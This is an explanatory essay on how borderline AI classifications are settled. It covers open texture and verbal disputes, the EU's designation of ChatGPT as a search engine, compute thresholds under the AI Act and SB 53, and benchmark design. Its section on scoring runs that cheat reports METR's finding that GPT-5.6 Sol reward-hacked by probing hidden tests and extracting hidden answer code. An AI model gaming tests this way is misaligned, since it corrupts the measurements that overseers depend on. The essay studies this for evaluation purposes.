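# How research and policy communities settle borderline classifications of new AI systems

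## Why new AI systems produce borderline cases

Researchers, regulators and companies sort AI systems into categories, and the choice of category can affect, for example, which law applies to a product or what a paper may claim about it. Most of the category terms are older than the systems, and engineers keep building systems that have some features of a category but lack others. This produces borderline cases, which competent users of a term who know the relevant facts can neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. Philosophers of language and law studied such cases long before chatbots existed, and their distinctions apply to AI systems with little change.

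A chatbot that can search the web, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a borderline case of a search engine. In the European Union the classification has legal consequences, because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, reserves its heaviest duties for search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. The act defines an online search engine, roughly, as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, a first for an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Someone could still have hesitated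 over that classification for four different reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A case is borderline only if doubt about how to classify it remains once the facts are known. Some of the doubt about ChatGPT comes from missing facts that someone with access could check, such as how often it searches and whose index it uses. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a figure of 46 percent for the share of queries on which ChatGPT uses its search function, and OpenAI says that it draws on third-party search providers. If the figure were a tenth of a percent, many people would classify ChatGPT differently.

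Even if everyone accepts the 46 percent figure, nobody could name the percentage of prompts a chatbot must look up online to count as a search engine. The phrase "in principle, all websites" raises the same problem. Nobody denies that Google is a search engine, yet it indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to an estimate that Lorente and Gardhouse quote. Both expressions are vague, like "tall" and "heap", because they have no exact cutoff. Lawmakers can set one for their own purposes, as the DSA does with its threshold of 45 million users.

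People may also agree on every number and still seem to disagree, because "search engine" has several related meanings. An engineer may mean software that crawls, indexes and ranks pages, while someone looking for a dentist open on Sunday may mean any tool that takes a typed query. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* described ChatGPT as not a search platform "in the strict sense of the term" and also quoted a Commission source who said it is "like a search engine". The two remarks are compatible. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, retells a similar example from William James, in which separating two meanings of "go round" ends the dispute. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means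 being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

With its search function off, ChatGPT answers from what training left in its parameters, and nobody can trace the answer to a particular page. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the drafters seem to have assumed that a service able to answer any question from the web would do so by finding pages. Their rule for counting a search engine's users refers to people who see information that the service has indexed. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT without search serves the same purpose as a search engine and that leaving it out would be too formalist. One could reply that a person who answers from memory is not searching. Neither more facts, nor a threshold, nor the earlier use of the word "search" would settle this disagreement.

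### Open texture and vagueness

In "Verifiability" (1945), the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the name "open texture" to doubt about unforeseen cases. He argued against the idea that observation can conclusively verify an ordinary statement such as "There is a cat next door". Suppose someone goes next door, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It would then be unclear whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann's other example is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. He answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that this possibility is enough for his argument. People define gold in a way that distinguishes it from the other metals and alloys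 they know. This serves their present needs, but it doesn't settle cases that nobody has thought about.

*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) defines a predicate *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether *P* holds of *a*. Established use includes attempts at definition, so defining a predicate carefully does not prevent open texture.

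Waismann insisted that open texture differs from vagueness. People apply "heap" and "pink" inconsistently every day, whereas their use of "gold" may be steady until an odd sample turns up. More accurate rules can also remedy vagueness, as Shapiro and Roberts illustrate with a rule to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, but they cannot remedy open texture, because nobody knows where the gaps are. Stewart Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, has since conceded that the formal definition may fail to separate the two, since on some views it also fits the middle of a series of men each a millimetre taller than the last. He suggests that open texture is distinctive because the troublesome cases typically come "out of the blue". Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann treats open texture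 as merely possible vagueness and conflates semantic points with epistemic ones. The second objection matters for AI because "we would not know what to say" and "there is nothing correct to say" are different claims, and Waismann's cat and gold examples establish only that we would not know what to say beyond dispute.

Open texture often becomes apparent when things that had always gone together separate. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" caused no trouble while one woman normally produced the ovum, carried the foetus and reared the child. Once medicine can separate these roles, it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother. Finding pages and answering questions had similarly gone together in the term "search engine".

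Borderline cases arise even in mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces in every polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Shapiro thinks nothing in two thousand years of geometry had settled whether the frame was a counterexample or not a polyhedron at all. Some mathematicians excluded such "monsters" and others looked for a more general theorem that covered them, and he judges that both approaches taught people a good deal about space.

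Gold may have been a poor example, because chemists now define it by atomic number and many philosophers hold that "gold" is a natural-kind term, meaning that it picks out whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. If so, scientists can find out whether the radiating substance is gold, and nobody needs to decide. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this, but they ask how anyone can tell which words work that way. They find it intuitive that artefact words such as "car" and "table" have open texture, and "search engine" is surely an artefact word.

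### Core and penumbra

Lawyers know the problem of borderline cases mainly through the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described it in a 1958 article and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. He argued that a general word in a rule has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones, which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

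Hart's examples are more ordinary than Waismann's, since roller skates already existed and a resurrected cat has to be imagined. Waismann also started from a strange object and asked what to call it, while Hart started from a word in a rule and asked what it covers. A regulator is nearly always in Hart's position, because the word is already in the statute, legal duties depend on it, and the regulator cannot answer "we are not sure." Hart concluded that a judge cannot decide a penumbral case by logic alone, so somebody has to take responsibility for the decision.

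Google Search is clearly an "online search engine" under the DSA. ChatGPT with search switched on also takes open queries and searches the web, but it composes an answer where Google traditionally lists links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the definition covers ChatGPT search because it allows results "in any format" and doesn't require links. Conventional search engines have also become more like ChatGPT, since Google and Bing now put machine-written summaries among their results, as Lorente and Gardhouse point out.

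### Decision or discovery

If the facts and the language leave a case open, it seems to follow that no amount of research will settle it. In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) drew that conclusion about whether a robot could be conscious, a much harder question than the one about search engines.

Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws describe both, although Oscar has electronic switches instead of neurons. They need not behave alike, since two people can obey the same laws and behave quite differently. Putnam examined the arguments on each side and found none that worked. Critics say that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a record plays music, but that objection fails for a robot that learns. Paul Ziff had suggested that structure determines whether a thing is alive, so a flower made of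 gears is a mechanism, not a plant. By that standard, an android made of soft, protoplasm-like material might be alive and conscious while a psychologically identical one made of hardware was neither. Putnam found nothing in the meaning of the English word "alive" that requires this conclusion. Materialists might identify a sensation with a brain process, but they offered no way to decide whether Oscar's different internal state was the same sensation.

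Putnam argues mainly by analogy. He imagines that the robots build machines of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher who has the full physical and psychological description of a ROBOT wonders whether it has sensations, and concludes that he can never know. Putnam says that we, looking on from outside, see no reason to believe the philosopher is missing any further fact. We are in the same position with robots as the robots are with ROBOTS. Putnam concludes that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until they do, the sentence "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam himself favoured treating them as members, though his commentator at the symposium found him "too ready to give robots the vote". Putnam thought that excluding Oscar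 for the hardness of his parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

One objection is that some questions of this sort have answers that nobody has yet found. The objector knows from his own case what a sensation is, so he thinks he knows what it would be for Oscar to have one, and that Oscar either has one or doesn't. Putnam replied that a sentence can be intelligible without having a truth value, as with "the present King of France is bald" when it is understood in the normal way. This shows only that the objector might be wrong. He also has some support, since pyrite was never gold, even when nobody could have said why. If "conscious" picks out an underlying nature as "gold" does, science might one day find whether Oscar shares it. Some philosophers go further and hold that even "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, in which case anyone who decides a borderline case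 is guessing at an answer that already exists.

The disagreement is about whether anything is left to find out once the physical and psychological description is complete. Putnam assumed that such a description was available. Nobody has one for any existing AI system, so even a reader who accepts his argument still has things to discover before deciding. His conclusion is much easier to accept for "search engine", since hardly anyone thinks search engines have a hidden nature to investigate.

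### What remains when the word is gone

Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about language. He calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and the rest of their disagreement arises wholly from that. In his test, the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is substantive and they can argue about that sentence directly. Otherwise, it was verbal. For example, two people who disagree over whether a man is a murderer will probably still disagree over whether he used the knife, but two people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute when they stop using the word "planet".

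There is an exception when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement, as when its only moral word is "good". Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with words for especially primitive concepts. A critic of Putnam could claim that "conscious" is one of these words, in which case the test would not settle the dispute over Oscar.

"Search engine" is not a primitive concept, so the test should work on the question of whether ChatGPT is one. The test involves replacing the term with two new ones. A *search engine-1* is a service that looks up web pages in answer to a query, and a *search engine-2* is a service that answers questions on any subject with information that came from the web by any route. ChatGPT is both when search is on, but only a search engine-2 when search is off. Both sides can accept all of this, which settles most of their disagreement.

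Some of the disagreement that survives is empirical. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research suggesting that for many factual questions a large model retrieves stored relations in a way that simple linear operations on its internal states can approximate. They liken this to an index, and researchers can study how close the likeness is. More of the disagreement is about what OpenAI ought to do, such as whether it should have to assess the risks its service poses to elections or minors and submit to independent audits. *Searching for Answers* argues partly on this ground, treating the traffic that publishers lose to chatbots as evidence for how to read the definition. This disagreement bears on the label only through a view about how officials should use the word, and Chalmers does not count such a link as making the original dispute substantive. By his test, then, the question whether ChatGPT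 is a search engine is mostly verbal. It is not *merely* verbal, in his terms, because the word has legal consequences. Even with the label applied, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions it raises to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

Shapiro and Roberts list three outcomes for a case that nobody foresaw: the community decides it one way or the other, the word acquires several meanings, or people coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". Rudolf Carnap's explication is similar but more deliberate, replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. Neither account covers who decides or how. In practice, people use five methods. One is stipulation, in which someone with the standing to do so fixes what a term will cover for a stated purpose,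 whatever it covered before. Testing replaces the concept with a measurement procedure and a rule for reading the result. People who use precedent compare the new system with earlier classifications and either follow them or explain why the case is different. An expert panel hears the arguments and delivers a judgement, sometimes by vote. Where nobody takes charge, usage settles the matter, as speakers gradually extend the word to the new system or stop applying it.

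## Settling the case by stipulated definition

Stipulating a definition for a new technology usually takes four steps. A rule-maker decides what the category is for, finds a measurable property that tends to go with it, sets a threshold for that property, and provides a way to change the threshold later. Companies do this too. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, reportedly once tied "AGI" to $100 billion in profits. But the best-documented case in AI is the regulation of models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators count these in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

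### From a purpose to a number

The EU's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-source developers also lose their exemption from some ordinary duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the category is meant "to capture the most advanced models", which at the time came from a handful of companies. Under the act, a model belongs in the category if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can check this before the model exists, and it is hard to check afterwards. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

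The European Commission set out the case for compute as a criterion in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Developers also have to reserve their computers in advance, so they can estimate the figure before training starts.

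The guidelines also use compute to define a lower and much broader category. The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't specify how many tasks or how well, and the Commission thought it infeasible to list them. A recital in the act suggests including models that have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of about that size and set the threshold at 10^23 operations. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academics and non-profits had trained purely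 for research, were unrepresentative.

The eight examples show that the compute threshold fits the recital only loosely. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5×10^22 operations, so it falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3×10^23 operations, so it falls above. A threshold of a billion parameters would have reversed both classifications. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model counts as one even if it is below the threshold.

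The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so they added annual revenue as a second measure. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

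All three thresholds appear unchanged in 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the amendments, still gives 10^25. Three days after the Omnibus took effect, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described 10^23 as the current indicative threshold for general-purpose models, and the National Law Review likewise gives 10^26 for California. Classification now matters more in Europe, however, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

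### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune another developer's model, meaning they train it further. It is often unclear whether the result is a new model, with a new provider who owes the legal duties, or an adjusted version of the old one. The Commission considers the modifier a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a measurable proxy for such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

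The European Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The parameter count in the formula above is the same for both runs and cancels out, so in effect a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" (*General FAQ*).

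Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 operations to train, so the one-third threshold is 1×10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 0.8×10^25 operations does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.1×10^25 normally does. Since the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification.

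That result depends on knowing the original figure. If the first developer has kept it secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 0.33×10^25, and both runs exceed that. The company with the 0.8×10^25 run would then become a provider because it didn't know the original figure, although its model is the same. If the original figure were known and slightly larger, neither company would become a provider. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8×10^25 for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a third of which is about 1.27×10^25.

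The Commission also accepts estimates of compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. An original model reported at 3×10^25 may have used between 2.1 and 3.9×10^25, which puts the one-third threshold between 0.7 and 1.3×10^25. Both runs fall inside that range.

The original developer could do the same 1.1×10^25 FLOP of extra training without creating a new model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of the main training run as part of one lifecycle, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. The difference makes some sense because the original provider already has duties for the model and must keep its risk assessment up to date.

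Two successive modifications are harder to classify. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 3×10^25 model with 0.6×10^25 operations and later does so again. Each run is below the threshold, but together they total 1.2×10^25. The Commission's criterion refers to "the modification" in the singular and has no rule for adding runs together. If each run is judged separately, the company never becomes a provider. The result is the same if the second run is measured against the modified model, now at 3.6×10^25. If the runs are added, the company becomes a provider partway through the second.

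Adding the two runs together seems the better reading when one company does both. The question is whether the model has changed significantly, and a pause halfway through training does not affect that. If it did, any company could escape the rule by splitting its training into parts. The right reading is less clear when a second company makes the second modification. That company used only 0.6×10^25 operations and may not know what the first company did, so adding the runs would make it answerable for someone else's work. But if the runs are not added, no provider is responsible for the changes to a heavily modified model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the act authoritatively. California's statute covers the single-company case by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that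 the developer applies.

The one-third line gives "significant change" a sharp cutoff, but "the modification" still has the open texture that Waismann described.

### When compute and capability come apart

Training compute is useful to a regulator only as long as models trained with more of it are generally more capable. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, describes an exception, estimating that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was nonetheless better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A legal threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

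Epoch attributes the reversal to post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on a large body of data. Until recently, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute on that initial stage, called pre-training, as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of training "reasoning models" that made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the experiments needed would have taken too long while competitors were catching up.

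Epoch had to estimate the compute for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, and it warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. It does not claim that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold, but its estimate undermines the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. Epoch expected the exception to be temporary because post-training compute was growing quickly and would soon make up a large share of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if the exception is temporary, regulators have to apply their thresholds while it lasts.

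The comparison also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch counted only the final training run, and it thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The Commission's guidelines exclude most of that difference, because providers need not count compute used for exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

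Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, raises the same problem. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. The Commission says that if the larger model generates training data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including any data it discards. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which may be far greater. A distilled model could therefore be highly capable and still have a modest official total.

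This gives developers some room to design around the threshold. They could stop training just short of it, split a modification into parts, or rely on distillation. There is little evidence that anyone has done so for legal reasons. Epoch explains OpenAI's choices by technical returns and commercial pressure and doesn't mention regulation. Developers also use distillation because smaller models are cheaper to run. A regulator looking at the total could not tell whether a developer was avoiding the threshold or had ordinary commercial reasons.

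### Contesting and moving the line

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. The AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can be both, and the Act has a separate procedure for each error.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the same notification, it can argue that its model should exceptionally be left out of the category. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit benchmark results or forecasts and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission then decides whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards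 as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Before rejecting a provider's case, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The extra duties apply throughout, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it tells the provider its decision. A later change in the facts can reopen the case. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification rather than a fixed level of capability. A model that barely exceeds 10^25 should therefore have a better chance of exemption as the leading models improve.

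The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It must find, using criteria in an annex to the act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to cover. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation takes effect more slowly than the presumption because the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. A capable model trained with little compute could be on sale for months before the Commission examines it.

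SB 53 classifies a foundation model by whether it exceeds 10^26 operations, and no California official can exempt a harmless model above that threshold or add a dangerous one below it. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem, writing in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

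California relies on periodic review instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit the frontier of AI development and recommend changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this as a response to scope creep, since a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing improves and investment grows. The department can only advise, so the definitions stay the same until the legislature amends them. Under the statute, the department must also prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, so these criteria may favour keeping it even after capability tests have become more accurate.

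The European Commission can itself amend the 10^25 threshold, through a delegated act, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Experts and several EU governments had asked for an update. Tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months, which is a lot for a category meant to capture the most advanced models, even if some come from the same few companies.

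Raising the threshold would help with only one of the two errors. Developers are buying more computers, so the rule becomes over-inclusive as ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, and a higher threshold would exclude those models. But training methods are also improving, which makes the rule under-inclusive because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Correcting that error would require a lower threshold, so no single number can correct both.

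Predictability is still valuable. A developer planning a training run can work out in advance whether it will have extra duties, and a start-up using a hundredth of the compute can usually stop worrying about the systemic-risk rules. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the lower, 10^23 criterion fairly straightforward to apply, which is probably right for most companies. The case for a compute threshold is strongest when, as in the EU, crossing it obliges a company to come forward and explain itself, and officials can correct the result. California's version is more predictable, but its mistakes last until the legislature acts. The drawback of the EU's corrections is that a provider contesting the presumption has to show what its model can do, and the Commission needs tests, not just a compute figure, to judge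 whether the provider is right.

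## Settling the case by a test

A test seems to let people settle a dispute about a word by observation. They agree on a procedure, someone carries it out, and the result determines whether the category applies. Researchers call this operationalization. Developers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to show what a model can do.

### From concept to verdict

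Testers make five choices to classify a system. They define the construct, the quantity they care about but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability. They choose tasks that should require it, fix the conditions under which the system attempts them, and decide how to score each attempt. They also set a cut-off, the score at which the category applies.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses the well-known benchmark GSM8K in roughly this way. The construct GSM8K is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model if only one of them provides one. A laboratory must also decide for itself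 what score would show that a model can reason.

The problem that made a case borderline can recur at any of these steps. Suppose someone wants to test whether a model "hallucinates". *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word for nonsensical output, for factual errors, for content missing from the input and for content missing from the training data. A model that summarises a news article and adds the correct date of an election, which the article left out, hallucinates in the third sense but not the second. The tester therefore has to choose a sense before choosing tasks.

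The choice of tasks matters just as much. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Whether the model is "good at mathematics" then depends partly on whether long multiplication is considered part of mathematics.

### Scoring the runs that cheat

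METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually work much faster than people.

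METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

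p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. AI researchers often call this reward hacking. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

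METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

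A hypothetical example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. A model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths and cheats more often on the longer tasks.

| Human task time | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate without cheating runs | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
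| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| **50% time horizon** | | | | **about 6 hours** | **16 hours** | **over 64 hours** |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three columns on the right. If cheating counts as success, the success rate never falls to 50 percent, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and any exact figure is an extrapolation. Discarding the cheating runs leaves only five attempts at the 64-hour tasks, and would leave none if the model had cheated on all ten. METR had this problem with Sol when it discarded the cheating runs and had no data left for several informative long tasks.

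The right rule depends on what the result is for. Marking cheating as failure suits a customer who asked for working software and didn't get it. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it. Discarding the runs avoids guessing whether the model would have succeeded, but it assumes they resemble the others. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, discarding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the model look better than it is. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill the task was not meant to measure, although somebody worried about cyberattacks might want to measure that skill too. METR's usual rule tends to give a low figure, which is a drawback for a regulator who wants to know the most a model could do.

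The ranking of models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

Even with a fixed rule, testers must decide which runs count as cheating. METR contrasts cheating with solving a task "within the expected evaluation constraints", and people can disagree about what a task's author expected. METR usually uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The final figure therefore depends on many small classifications, each of which may have its own borderline cases.

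METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

### What belongs to the system

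In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3, which is designed to measure "agentic intelligence". *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides this into exploring, modelling how an environment works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a solution. The tasks are turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out how to win. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

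When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released, the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on the same games: 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests, and what happens when the record of a game gets too long. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

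OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers say they were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction.

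The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but with the Standard harness it reached 62.7 percent only at the maximum setting and scored 17.5 percent on "low". Differences of a point or two mean less, because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead of averaging several. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, although every Astra run in the published results cost more than $17,000.

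The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore raises the question of whether the memory features are part of the system under test. OpenAI can say they are, since it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Human players also remember their thinking from the previous move, and it would be odd to test a person's intelligence by erasing that memory after every turn. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

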